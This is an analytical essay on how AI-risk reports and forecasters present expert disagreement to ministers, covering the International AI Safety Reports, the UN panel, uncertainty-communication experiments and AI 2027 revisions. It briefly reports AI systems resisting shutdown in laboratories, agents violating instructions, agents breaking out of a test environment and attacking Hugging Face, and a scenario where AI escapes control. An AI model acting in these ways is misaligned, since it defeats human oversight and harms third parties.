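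The American government has moved away from both bodies. A Commerce Department official advised on the 2024 and 2025 editions of the International AI Safety Report, but Bengio and colleagues do not list the United States among the countries for 2026. The United Nations says the General Assembly created the panel by consensus. When the Assembly voted on the members six months later, 117 countries voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against (Desmarais, 2026, for Euronews). Two of the 40 members are American, but they don't speak for their government. So neither 2026 report shows what the US government's own advisers would have disputed.

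The International AI Safety Reports recommend no specific policies, and the UN panel describes its work as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". The panel doesn't always keep to that. Its members write that AI agents, systems that act on their own towards a goal, are a change that "demands action", and they call a UN-based platform "one promising option" for talks between governments, companies and scientists. That may be good advice, but a UN panel is not the most neutral source for it.

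### "Some experts" and "other experts"

The interim International AI Safety Report says that some experts thought a slowdown in AI progress "by far most likely", while others thought extremely rapid progress "possible or likely". One expert could hold both views, although the wording suggests two opposing camps. Someone who gives a 70% chance of a slowdown and a 5% chance of extremely rapid progress thinks that the first is by far most likely and that the second is possible.

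The 2025 edition has the same fault. It reports that some experts "think that such risks are decades away", referring to large-scale job losses, AI-enabled attacks and loss of control, while others think AI "could" cause society-scale harm within a few years. Someone whose median date for such harm is 2050, with a 10% chance by 2028, could agree with both views. The sentence also groups three different dangers, and an expert might expect AI-enabled attacks soon but think loss of control will never happen.

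The International AI Safety Report describes three expert views on loss of control in the next several years. Some experts consider it "implausible", some consider it "likely to occur", and others see a "modest-likelihood risk" that deserves attention because it would be so severe. The report does not give the share of experts who hold each view. A minister should respond differently if the groups are equal in size than if nine experts in ten belong to one of them. The report could have cited the 2023 AI Impacts survey, which was an imperfect match but included proportions.

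The interim edition better explains why experts disagree. It says their views often differ because they have different expectations about society, such as how hard it will try to limit the risks and how well that will work. So a low risk estimate, like a low P(doom), may already assume that governments will act.

None of the four reports has an official likelihood scale like the IPCC's. Bengio and colleagues write that AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks" and call both a plateau and a dramatic acceleration "plausible", without defining either word numerically. The British government, which provides part of the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report, already had the probability yardstick, and its cyber security centre applies it to AI. The writers may have thought the evidence too weak to support a scale, but they still use terms like "likely".

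The International AI Safety Reports do better at describing analytic confidence. The 2026 edition separates risks with robust evidence, such as harm from AI-generated media, from risks for which the evidence comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Most sections also list evidence gaps, meaning questions that nobody can yet answer rather than questions on which experts disagree. On progress to 2030, the 2026 edition says that researchers can't reliably predict when capabilities will appear, know little about limits on data, energy and chips, and have hardly any evidence on how far AI can speed up its own development.

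The UN panel explains disagreement most informatively when it discusses economics. Its members report forecasts of AI's effect on productivity that range from under 1% over ten years to a scenario in which output rises tenfold while real wages fall sharply. They also cite a survey of economists, AI researchers, policy specialists and superforecasters. In a footnote, they add that most of the experts' disagreement was about economic effects within each of the survey's scenarios for AI progress, not about which scenario would occur. So even if everyone knew how fast AI would advance, most of the dispute about its economic effects would remain. That could lead a finance minister to put more effort into studying how firms and workers adapt.

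The same footnote gives 1.2% a year a different meaning from the main text. In the main text, it is the amount AI will add to growth in total factor productivity, the output that extra workers and capital can't explain. In the footnote, it is the total growth rate of productivity. If productivity would grow by 1% a year without AI, the main text implies growth of about 2.2%, while the footnote implies that AI adds only 0.2 points.

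The panel also compares two studies of jobs. In the United States, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by about 15% relative to other workers, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel takes this as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. The results may also differ because the studies measured different people, since the American figure is for the youngest workers in the most affected jobs.

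### Scenarios and probabilities in the 2026 edition

For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the subject to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, where the evidence is weakest. To be more specific about the future, they also used four scenarios from the OECD, each with a historical analogue, and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute.

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Historical analogue |
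|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly do some tasks that take people hours, but make unreliable assistants | Passenger aircraft, whose speed climbed from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at 500 knots |
| Progress slows | Useful assistants that can work a computer and retain relevant memories | Antibiotics, which researchers found rapidly from the 1940s to the 1960s and then more slowly |
| Progress continues | Expert collaborators that do many month-long professional tasks on a computer | Moore's law, the doubling of computing power on chips about every two years for five decades |
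| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people in cognitive tasks, working on their own towards broad goals | DNA sequencing, which improved at a rising rate from 2000 to 2020 |

Bengio and colleagues call all four scenarios plausible and write that there is "little expert consensus" on which is most likely. The analogues make the scenarios easier to remember and show that each kind of curve has happened before, but they don't show how often, because each was chosen to fit its scenario. Listing the scenarios in four table rows might also lead readers to give each a 25% chance, which nobody has claimed.

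The same chapter also includes probabilities from a pilot study in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. The forecasters' estimate rose to 18% in scenarios where AI beats human researchers at month-long research projects. This must be the superforecasters' estimate, since the experts' was already 20%.

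Those figures also say something about the superforecasters' view of AI research. If the chance of a sharp acceleration is 18% when AI reaches that level, and 8% overall, then the chance that AI reaches it can be at most:

0.08 / 0.18 ≈ 0.44

It would be exactly 44% only if they thought acceleration was impossible otherwise. This bound is rough because the inputs are medians, but it suggests where the two groups might differ. They could disagree about whether AI will become a good researcher or about how much difference that would make, and an official could ask each group both questions.

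The 20% and the 8% are estimates for a different event from the scenario in which progress accelerates. They come from a pilot study question about the speed of progress over two years, while the scenario describes what AI can do by 2030. Five years of steady improvement could produce a very capable system without any two-year burst.

### One finding on its way to the summary

Many readers of the 2026 edition will stop at the executive summary, which describes progress to 2030 in much less detail than the chapter does.

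| Part of the 2026 edition | What a reader learns about progress to 2030 |
|---|---|
| Chapter text | The four scenarios in detail; the 20% and 8% estimates; a trend in the length of software tasks, with its limits; training runs with roughly 3,000 times more computing power |
| Box at the head of the chapter | A range from plateau to rapid acceleration; "little expert consensus" on the likeliest path; software tasks lasting several days by 2030 if trends hold; 125 times more computing power |
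| Executive summary | Progress could "slow or plateau", continue or "accelerate dramatically"; current trends are "consistent with continued improvement" |
| Introduction | "Most experts expect that AI will continue to improve" |

The box drops the probabilities. It does say that experts disagree on the most likely path, but the executive summary leaves this out and points gently towards continued improvement. The summary also includes none of the new forecasts, which is odd because Bengio's foreword presents them as one of the main changes to the edition. It could have said in one line that AI forecasting experts put the chance of a sharp acceleration at 20% and superforecasters at 8%.

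The computing figures also changed between the chapter and its box. The power used in the largest training runs has been growing about fivefold a year, and:

5 × 5 × 5 = 125  
5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 3,125

The figure of 125 represents three years of growth, and 3,000 represents about five. The two periods probably have different start or end dates, but the report doesn't explain the difference. An official who copied the number from the box would report about 25 times less growth than one who read on.

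In the executive summary, the UN panel's members make a related claim, that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, they write, AI agents will "soon" finish work that takes programmers days or weeks. Bengio and colleagues had been more careful. They projected that by 2030 AI would complete well-defined tasks lasting several days 80% of the time, and warned that this success rate is probably too low for many professional uses. The UN panel's projection gives no date or success rate, and it includes work that takes weeks.

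Press reports then made the panel's warning about control stronger. The panel wrote that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, reported this as a warning that nothing guarantees AI will remain under human control. People losing control of AI would be a much larger event than an agent breaking a rule. The panel had also written that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, so the journalists' concern had a basis. But they left out that the panel's examples of AI systems resisting shutdown came from laboratories.

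### How the 2026 edition held up

Bengio and colleagues report that experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 50% chance that AI would reach 55% accuracy by 2027, and the same chance that it would reach 75% by 2030, on "undergraduate-level" problems from FrontierMath, a set of difficult unpublished mathematics problems. The UN panel's members put the best score at 88% in 2026, up from 19% in January 2025, in a chart that ends in the spring. AI had apparently passed the level forecast for 2030 a few months after Bengio and colleagues' edition came out.

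The two sources may not describe the same problems. The UN panel's chart covers Tiers 1 to 3 of FrontierMath. Bengio and colleagues explain in a technical supplement that about a quarter of the problems are at the level of the mathematics olympiad, half need graduate-level knowledge and a quarter are research questions. None of these is plainly "undergraduate-level". If the forecast covered only the easiest quarter, an overall score of 88% allows for a lower score there. In the worst case, every mistake fell in that quarter:

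1 − 0.12 / 0.25 = 0.52

That would be just under 55%. But AI would then have solved every graduate and research problem while failing nearly half of the easy ones, so it has almost certainly passed the forecast's first threshold.

One outcome is weak evidence about a 50% forecast, but the gap between 2030 and 2026 is stronger evidence. Bengio and colleagues give only the median accuracy for each date, so a reader can't see whether the experts gave 88% by 2026 a small chance or none. Forecasters had also underestimated AI at the 2025 mathematics olympiad.

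The software trend in the 2026 edition also went out of date quickly. The edition reported that AI could complete 30-minute tasks 80% of the time, and that this task length was doubling every seven months. In May 2026 METR reported 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos preview, an increase of about 2.6 doublings. At the edition's rate, that increase would have taken 18 months, until 2027. The tests behind the two measurements may differ, but the gap is large.

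Bengio and colleagues' judgement that current systems "lack the capabilities" for loss of control is harder to mark as right or wrong. They define loss of control as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Five months after they wrote this, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. If OpenAI could still shut them down, this was not a loss of control by that definition. But a minister who had remembered only that phrase would have been badly surprised by the attack.

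Some of this is due to timing. Bengio and colleagues used evidence published before December 2025. The 2025 edition went out of date before publication, because the team stopped writing on 5 December 2024 and OpenAI then released test results for a model called o3. The model did far better than its predecessors in programming and science, and it did well on a test of abstract reasoning that, Bengio wrote, "many experts, including myself, thought was out of reach until recently". He added a note at the front telling readers to bear the new capabilities in mind when they read the risk assessments, and the writers put footnotes in the key findings that referred to the note.

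That was a good fix, but it only covers the weeks before publication. An official who opens the 2026 edition in January 2027 will be reading it 13 months after its cut-off. By then, the length of tasks that AI can do will be 3.6 times what the edition describes if it has doubled every seven months, or 9.5 times if it has doubled every four months. The UN panel plans to publish short briefs on urgent subjects between its annual reports, which could shorten the lag if they include forecasts. Its next annual report is for a meeting of governments in May 2027.

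### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Reports call the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". AI can gain abilities faster than researchers can study the dangers. If governments act on little evidence, their measures may be useless or unnecessary. If they wait for more, society may be unprepared or too late to prevent harm. The 2026 edition adds that early measures can also cause harm, and that governments can get stuck with ones that don't work.

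The UN panel's members adopted the dilemma between acting too early and acting too late, citing the International AI Safety Report, but their executive summary leaves out the risk of acting too early. They write that governments need evidence, but "by the time the evidence exists, it might be too late". The web page for the United Nations' *Preliminary Report* has the same omission, and The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* put the problem at the top of its list of details. At the launch, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told governments "do not wait", as UN News (2026) reported. He may be right, and urging action is part of his job, but the dilemma doesn't settle whether governments should act now or wait. The panel's co-chairs described the report more modestly, as a common baseline of evidence for all governments, according to Mila,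 Bengio's research institute.

The dilemma appears in both reports, but these are not two independent opinions, because Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. He also argues publicly for stronger safeguards.

Whether waiting makes sense depends on the probability of the danger and on how often evidence would come too late. Suppose a safeguard costs £1 billion and would prevent a loss of £10 billion. To keep things simple, suppose too that the loss happens only if AI progress accelerates sharply, with probability p. A government that waits will get clear evidence in time in half of those cases and will then pay for the safeguard. In the other half it will suffer the loss. The expected costs in billions are:

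Act now: 1  
Wait: p × (½ × 10 + ½ × 1) = 5.5p

If the government uses the AI forecasting experts' estimate of 20%, the expected loss from waiting is 1.1 and it should act now. If it uses the superforecasters' 8%, the expected loss is 0.44 and it should wait. The executive summary leaves out this disagreement, which could decide the policy.

The other side of the dilemma appears if the early safeguard is a poor one. If it works only half the time, acting now costs:

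1 + 0.20 × ½ × 10 = 2

Waiting is then cheaper, at 1.1, even on the higher estimate. A minister who knew only that evidence may arrive too late would not realize this.

### Whether such a wide range is any use

Bengio and colleagues have good reasons for giving a range from stagnation to human-level AI within four years. Researchers can't predict when particular capabilities will appear, and no method is trusted enough to rule out either end. Policymakers can also err by underestimating AI or by overreacting to technical advances with little practical use. A minister could fairly complain that such a wide range is no help, because any policy will look wise in one of the scenarios. They conclude that planning for several scenarios is "essential".

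That advice is sound, but planning for several futures means checking each policy against all of them, and the scenarios don't include that check. A small unit to monitor AI would be useful in three of the four scenarios and would waste a little money if progress stalled. A scheme to retrain a quarter of a country's office workers might be worthwhile only in the last two. The writers could add such checks without recommending any policy, since a statement like "this measure is worthwhile only if progress continues or accelerates" leaves the choice to the minister.

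They could also have told readers how to recognise each scenario early. They advise governments to watch AI's performance on real-world tasks, the rate of algorithmic innovation and the appearance of new kinds of ability, but give no values that would signal a move between scenarios. The FrontierMath score could have been used for this, despite its limits. By spring 2026 the score was hard to reconcile with a stall that began just after 2025, though progress could still stall later.

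The 2025 International AI Safety Report says that advances "could be anything from slow to extremely rapid" because its writers chose to include every camp. The line does read like a cautious finding that nobody minds signing, which fits the objection that a group that has to agree will settle on such findings. But the report doesn't need consensus, because its writers control the text.

The UN panel works by consensus, and its account of progress is bolder than that of the International AI Safety Reports. The panel says that improvement "has not slowed down and is potentially accelerating". It describes only one path for the future, in which AI agents lead to networks of agents and, in the long term, to systems that improve themselves. It mentions shortages of energy and data but offers no scenario in which progress stops. It also writes that the risk of losing control "grows significantly"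 as systems gain autonomy, without mentioning the experts who, 18 months earlier, had thought such a loss implausible in the next several years.

Consensus doesn't reliably make a report cautious, but it can hide dissenting members on either side. Caution also means different things to scientists and ministers, because a careful scientist avoids claiming a danger that the evidence doesn't establish, while a careful minister wants to hear about it before then. A paragraph of dissent under the member's name would serve both, because the panel could keep its agreed text and the minister could still read the views of a member who finds it too calm or too alarmed.

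## Experiments on telling decision-makers that experts disagree

When experts leave their disagreements out of a report, it is often because they fear that ministers who knew of them would trust the report less or do nothing. Psychologists have tested for these effects in news readers, sports fans and insurers, and the results depend on how the writer discloses the uncertainty.

One survey can produce several kinds of disclosure. An adviser could report what researchers told the newest AI Impacts survey about extinction or a similar disaster in three ways:

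- **A numerical range:** "Researchers put the risk at 10%, and the middle half of their answers run from 1% to 25%."
- **A verbal hedge:** "Researchers put the risk at 10%, but there is some uncertainty and it could be higher or lower."
- **Open conflict:** "A quarter of researchers put the risk at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 25% or more."

The range and the conflict use the same figures, but the range sounds like a margin of error that everyone accepts, while the conflict suggests that some experts are badly wrong.

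### What ranges and hedges do to trust

In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) reported four online experiments with 4,249 people in Britain. They measured trust in the numbers and trust in their source, since people can doubt a number without doubting whoever produced it. In one experiment, 1,122 people read about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Some saw the estimate with a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), and some saw it with a statement that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure could be "somewhat higher or lower".

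On a scale from 1 to 7, trust in the number averaged 4.52 with no caveat, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the hedge. Trust in the writers of the report averaged 4.55, 4.58 and 4.19. Only the hedge made a statistically significant difference to either.

The table pools all four experiments. Its figures are effect sizes (d), the gap between a group's average answer and the average among people who saw no caveat, divided by the standard deviation of individual answers.

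| Caveat | How uncertain the number seemed | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range around an estimate | +0.43 | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Explicit verbal hedge | +0.88 | −0.55 | −0.21 |

Suppose you pick at random one person who saw the bare number and one who saw it with a caveat. If answers follow a bell curve, the first person will trust the number more about 54% of the time when the caveat is a range and about 65% of the time when it is a hedge. If the caveat had no effect, this would happen 50% of the time.

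A fall in trust is sometimes appropriate. Someone who had taken an unemployment figure for an exact count should trust it less on learning that it is an estimate. But people hardly responded to the size of the uncertainty. In one experiment the widest range was four times as wide as the narrowest, but people did not see the number as significantly more uncertain. Across ranges and hedges, people trusted the number and its source slightly more when the uncertainty was smallest than when it was in the middle, while trust at the largest uncertainty did not differ significantly from either. Vivalt and Coville found that aid officials similarly neglected the size of the uncertainty. A minister may therefore react to "between 1% and 25%" much as they would to "between 8% and 12%".

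Adding a single word such as "estimated" or "around" did not reduce readers' trust, but only because they didn't notice any uncertainty. A writer who adds "an estimated" to an AI forecast meets a formal duty to hedge but tells the minister almost nothing about how uncertain the forecast is.

The team also ran an experiment with real news readers. On 15 October 2019 the BBC News website randomly showed visitors one of three versions of an article on unemployment, which gave the rate as "3.9%", "an estimated 3.9%" or "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Among the 1,531 readers in the final sample, those who saw the range rated the figure slightly more uncertain than those who saw only "3.9%" (3.56 against 3.31 out of 7). Trust in the figure and in the statisticians did not differ significantly. These readers had volunteered, three-quarters were men, and most already trusted the statisticians,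 so the experiment is weak evidence about how a hostile audience would respond.

Someone could in principle establish last summer's unemployment rate, but an AI forecast concerns the future. People might forgive uncertainty about the future more easily, or they might distrust a forecast from the start. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, compared estimates of existing facts with forecasts, using COVID-19 figures. They first gave 10,519 people in 12 countries an estimate that 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care, either alone or with a range of 10% to 34% or a verbal hedge. They then showed 2,309 people in Britain either current or projected deaths.

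A range slightly lowered trust in the number but did not affect trust in its source, and the results were similar for projections and current figures. Simply stating that uncertainty existed could lower trust in both the number and its source. But Kerr and colleagues cite another study in which people shown a range for future COVID-19 deaths reported less trust in scientists generally than people shown a single number.

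### Whether people follow uncertain advice

People can rate a forecaster as trustworthy and still ignore the forecast. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) ran 11 studies in which 4,806 people received advice about an uncertain event. People rated advisers lower for saying they were "not sure", but not for giving a range, a percentage or a judgement that one outcome was "more likely" than another. Most people who had to choose between two advisers chose the one who included uncertainty. Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* reports one exception, that people disliked a confident adviser who added "probably".

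*Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice...* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) then tested what people did with the advice. Across 12 studies, 17,615 people predicted sports results, COVID-19 deaths or other people's preferences, and could earn a bonus for accuracy. After making their own prediction, each person saw one from a statistical model or a human adviser. For an American football game, some people read only that the model's best prediction was a total of 45 points. Others also read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60.

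In most of the studies people then chose which prediction to submit, their own or the adviser's. In others they could revise their own, and the researchers calculated how far they had moved:

weight of advice = (final prediction − first prediction) / (adviser's prediction − first prediction)

Someone who first guesses 35, sees advice of 45 and changes to 41 has moved 6/10 of the way to the advice. In 11 of the 12 studies, people followed the advice more when it came with an interval, though the difference was not always statistically significant. The effect didn't depend on the width of the interval, the quality of the advice or whether people knew the adviser's record. Gaertig and Simmons suggest that an interval shows people when their own guess is unreasonable. For example, a fan who guessed 70 points and then sees "between 30 and 60" has a reason to lower the guess.

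That is good evidence against the belief that advisers must sound certain, but participants gave up nothing by following the model, while a minister who follows a forecast may have to spend money or pass a law. The intervals also came from past results, betting odds and established models. An AI forecaster can use the same format but has no comparable record to base the intervals on. People ignored both the width of the intervals and the adviser's record, which suggests that they might follow a baseless interval just as readily.

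Ranges also affect how people judge a forecaster afterwards. *The effects of presenting imprecise probabilities in intelligence forecasts* (Dieckmann, Mauro and Slovic, 2010) reports three studies in which participants read invented intelligence forecasts. Each forecast combined a written account of the evidence with a probability, given as either a single figure or a range. In hindsight, participants tended to blame the forecaster less and find the source more credible if the forecast had contained a range. The written account seemed to influence them less when a range came with it. In one study, participants found the range more useful for decisions when the probability was high and the single figure more useful when it was low, which is a drawback of using ranges in forecasts of AI catastrophe, where many estimates are low.

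An agency might favor ranges merely because they reduce blame. If an analyst says "between 20% and 60%" and the event happens, the range is no more correct than a forecast of 40% would have been. Analysts who learn that ranges protect them could widen every range until it is useless. As with single probabilities, the remedy is to keep the forecasts and check them against events.

### Whether open conflict is worse

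*A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) compares ways of admitting uncertainty in science, drawing on 48 publications that contain 68 experiments on 38,947 people. It sorts the uncertainty into four types: a gap in knowledge, a numerical range or probability, disagreement among scientists or in the evidence, and the general possibility that scientific conclusions will change.

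Most of the harmful effects, such as lower belief or credibility, came from experiments on disagreement. Telling people that experts disagree never had a positive effect, while giving them ranges or probabilities had only positive effects or none. These findings don't cover experiments in which people read competing messages one after another, which is how officials usually encounter disagreement at hearings.

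*The effects of uncertainty frames in three science communication topics* (Gustafson and Rice, 2019) tested four types of uncertainty, including expert disagreement, on 2,247 Americans. The topics were climate change, the labelling of genetically modified food and machinery hazards. Uncertainty usually made no significant difference to what people believed or intended to do, though disagreement occasionally had a small negative effect.

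*A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) pooled the results of 43 articles. Expert disagreement made attitudes slightly worse (d = −0.12), as did ranges and probabilities (d = −0.15). Neither affected credibility. The effect on attitudes partly contradicts the 2020 review, in which numerical uncertainty looked harmless.

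The size of the experiments may explain some of the difference. An experiment needs about 700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.15. The experiments in the 2020 review averaged 573 people in total, so many of them would have missed a small harm from ranges. The two teams also chose different articles. The pooled figures give an adviser little reason to think that disclosing a disagreement does much more damage than giving a range, and both effects are small.

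### Insurers who had to set a price

Insurers have to act on expert disagreements more often than the public does. In *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?* (Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues, 2011), 80 people who worked for American insurance companies, about two-thirds of them actuaries, priced cover for an imaginary area of 1,000 homes. Each home severely damaged by a fire, flood or hurricane would lead to a $100,000 claim. Two risk-modelling firms had estimated a home's yearly chance of such damage.

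Each insurer priced all three hazards. For one hazard, both firms put the risk at 1%. For another, both said they couldn't be precise but agreed on a range of 0.5% to 2%. For the third, one firm confidently said 0.5% and the other confidently said 2%. The researchers varied which hazard came with which kind of estimate, then asked insurers for the lowest premium they would charge for a year, before administrative costs. At a 1% risk, the average yearly loss is $1,000 a home.

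| Hazard | Both firms say 1% | Both say 0.5–2% | One says 0.5%, the other 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | $1,137 | $1,614 | $1,479 |
| Flood | $1,342 | $1,620 | $1,758 |
| Hurricane | $1,369 | $1,549 | $1,765 |
| All three | $1,281 | $1,596 | $1,668 |
| All three, median | $1,000 | $1,500 | $1,925 |

All rows except the last give geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high prices. Insurers charged 25% more when the firms agreed on a range than when they agreed on 1%, and 30% more when the firms conflicted. Cabantous and colleagues had predicted that insurers would charge more for conflict than for an agreed range, but across all three hazards they charged only 4.5% more, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference was 8.5% for flood and 13.9% for hurricane, neither statistically significant. For fire, insurers charged 8.3% less for conflict, a difference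 that was just statistically significant.

The premiums don't establish an aversion to conflict beyond a general dislike of uncertainty, though the medians suggest there could be one. Half the insurers who faced a conflict charged at least $1,925, close to the $2,000 they would need if the more pessimistic firm were right. The researchers tested average premiums, so their tests don't show whether the gap between the medians is due to chance.

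Even the general dislike of uncertainty may be smaller than it looks. The researchers treated 1% as the middle of 0.5% and 2% because it is the geometric mean. An insurer who gives each firm equal weight would take the ordinary average:

½ × 0.5% + ½ × 2% = 1.25%, or a yearly loss of $1,250 a home

Measured against that loss, the mark-ups on the average premiums are:

Both firms say 1%: 1,281 / 1,000 = 1.28  
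Both say 0.5–2%: 1,596 / 1,250 = 1.28  
The firms conflict: 1,668 / 1,250 = 1.33

On those figures, the insurers added no more for an agreed range than for a known risk. The medians still show an extra charge, with mark-ups of 1.00, 1.20 and 1.54. Cabantous and colleagues checked their result against the ordinary average, but the loss is given as $1,125 instead of $1,250 in their accepted manuscript, which makes the insurers look more averse to uncertainty than they were.

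A minister advised by two camps of AI experts faces the same choice of average. If the camps estimate 2% and 40%, the ordinary average is 21% and the geometric mean is about 9%. A precaution worth taking above 10% would therefore be justified under the ordinary average but not under the geometric mean. The ordinary average is right for someone who thinks each camp is equally likely to be correct, by Friedman and Zeckhauser's urn argument.

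The insurers also rated the modelling firms' competence. For fire, all 26 insurers who saw the firms agree on 1% thought them competent, compared with 60% of those who saw them conflict. For hurricanes, conflict did not lower the ratings, with 66% thinking the firms competent when they agreed and 69% when they conflicted. For hurricanes, 52% of the insurers also thought there was something unusual about two firms giving exactly the same figure, slightly more than the 46% who thought so about a conflict.

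Cabantous and colleagues suggest that insurers expect experts to agree on house fires because there are plenty of records, and expect hurricane models to differ. They did not test this explanation, but it makes sense. AI catastrophe has no records, so an official who understands that may think no worse of experts who disagree, and might reasonably be suspicious if they all gave the same number. An official who assumes that AI researchers can calculate the risk, as actuaries can for fires, is more likely to blame the researchers for disagreeing. An adviser could therefore explain why nobody can calculate the risk before reporting that the estimates conflict. This suggestion is an inference from research on floods and fires, and the insurers were specialists in risk, unlike most ministers.

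### Doubt as a way to delay

Van der Bles and colleagues quote Osman and others, who argue against the drive for transparency about the scientific process because they think openness about uncertainty does more harm than good. One worry is that officials will use uncertainty as a reason to wait. Gustafson and Rice cite earlier research in which uncertainty helped people justify carrying on as they were. The insurers' answers can't settle this question because they were asked for a price and had no option to postpone the decision.

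The other worry is that opponents of a policy will exploit an honest admission of uncertainty. The tobacco industry argued that the health effects of smoking were uncertain. Gustafson and Rice also cite the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway on the "unsettled science" message, which people used to mislead the public about tobacco and climate research. These campaigns aimed to create doubt, and they worked because listeners who can't judge the evidence hear "scientists disagree" and assume that the question is open.

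These precedents are a warning, but they apply only partly to AI. The campaigners exaggerated the doubt about dangers for which scientists had strong evidence. Experts disagree widely about AI catastrophe, so an adviser who hides the disagreement misleads the minister by understating the doubt. Someone who wants delay can still use an honest account, because "experts disagree" is true whether one expert in a hundred dissents or half do.

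Reporting what share of experts holds each view makes the tactic harder. A lobbyist can exploit "experts disagree" more easily than "Half of the researchers put the risk at 10% or more, and a quarter put it at 1% or less". The lobbyist could still quote only the second figure, and a campaigner on the other side only the first. But if both figures are in one short sentence, anyone who drops one makes a visible choice to do so. Journalists can also misrepresent the balance of opinion unintentionally, by giving each side one guest. Laura Helmuth, then an editor at The Washington Post, told a colloquium on science communication that journalists had become better at avoiding this false balance.

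The adviser should also tell the minister when both camps' estimates justify the same precaution, so that the minister can answer an opponent who calls the science unsettled.

### What concealment costs

At the same colloquium, the economist Charles Manski argued that hiding uncertainty is the greater danger. He calls making exact predictions from weak evidence "incredible certitude". His main example is the Congressional Budget Office, which gives the US Congress a single ten-year cost estimate for each proposed law, with no measure of its uncertainty. He speculated that its analysts either think politicians can't cope with ranges or fear damaging the office's reputation for impartiality. He warned that the agreement to take the figures at face value could break down, and that people who get used to false precision may stop caring whether figures are true.

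The philosopher O'Neill, cited in a 2019 review by van der Bles and colleagues, argues that openness might build trust in authorities. The experiments give this view only limited support. In the 2020 studies, admitting uncertainty never significantly raised trust in a number or its source. The better argument for disclosure is that it does little harm and protects against something worse.

That argument can be put as a comparison. Suppose disclosing a disagreement now costs an agency an amount of trust d, while having someone else reveal it later costs D, and the chance of that happening is q. Concealment pays only if:

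q × D < d

The pooled experiments suggest that forecasters lose little trust by admitting that experts disagree. Dieckmann, Mauro and Slovic give some reason to think that they lose more if they hide a disagreement and it comes out, since people blamed forecasters more for single figures than for ranges, but nobody in those studies had hidden anything. The chance of discovery varies more between subjects than either loss of trust does. An intelligence agency can sometimes keep a dissent secret for months, as happened with the Iraq estimate. AI researchers argue in public, sign open letters and testify to legislatures, so a minister who hears only one side will probably hear the other within weeks. When discovery is almost certain, concealment preserves more trust only if people forgive a hidden disagreement more readily than an admitted one.

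An experiment could measure D directly. Researchers could tell one group of officials that experts put an AI risk at 10%, then show them a news story about the quarter who say 1% or less and the quarter who say 25% or more. Another group would get the 10% estimate and the spread of opinion from the start. Both groups would then say how much they trusted the agency and how much they would spend in response to its next warning.

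## Revised forecasts: AI 2027 and METR's time horizons

An adviser who tells a minister that experts disagree may have to report a few months later that one of those experts has changed their mind. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project have publicly revised their forecasts more often than most. They published a scenario set largely in 2027, spent nine months moving their dates later, and then moved them earlier three times in a row.

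### A scenario with a year in its title

*AI 2027* describes, with dates, how AI systems might automate AI research and become far more capable than people. The systems escape control in one of its two endings. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) called the scenario their "best guess" about what superhuman AI might look like and wrote, "Our goal is predictive accuracy."

When drafting of *AI 2027* began in January 2024, Kokotajlo's median year for AGI was 2027. By publication in April 2025 it was 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. Scott Alexander, a co-author, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the most likely single year, and because it "would be annoying to change".

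A most likely year can come well before the median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI these chances:

2025: 5%; 2026: 12%; 2027: 20%; 2028: 15%; 2029: 10%; 2030: 8%; later or never: 30%

The most likely year for AGI to arrive is 2027, but there is an 80% chance that it will not arrive that year, and the cumulative probability passes 50% only in 2028. A scenario has to give its events dates, and the most likely year is a defensible choice. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland argued that working through a future in detail is valuable even if that future is unlikely.

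AI 2027 has a year in its title and "predictive accuracy" on its first page, so readers will reasonably take that year as the prediction. US Vice President JD Vance said in a May 2025 interview that he had read the paper. The team did not state on the opening page until November 2025 that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

### Later, then earlier

The table gives each revision since publication. The forecasts are medians, and the milestone changes from row to row.

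| Date | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI in 2028 | AGI in 2031 | Publication of AI 2027 |
| July 2025 | No change | AGI in 2033 | Corrections to their model; evidence that AI could slow programmers down |
| August 2025 | AGI at the end of 2029 | No change | A conversation with the researcher Ryan Greenblatt |
| November 2025 | AGI around 2030 | AGI in 2035 | Progress slower than the scenario; early results from a new model |
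| January 2026 | AGI in December 2030 | AGI in January 2035 | The finished model, with their own adjustments |
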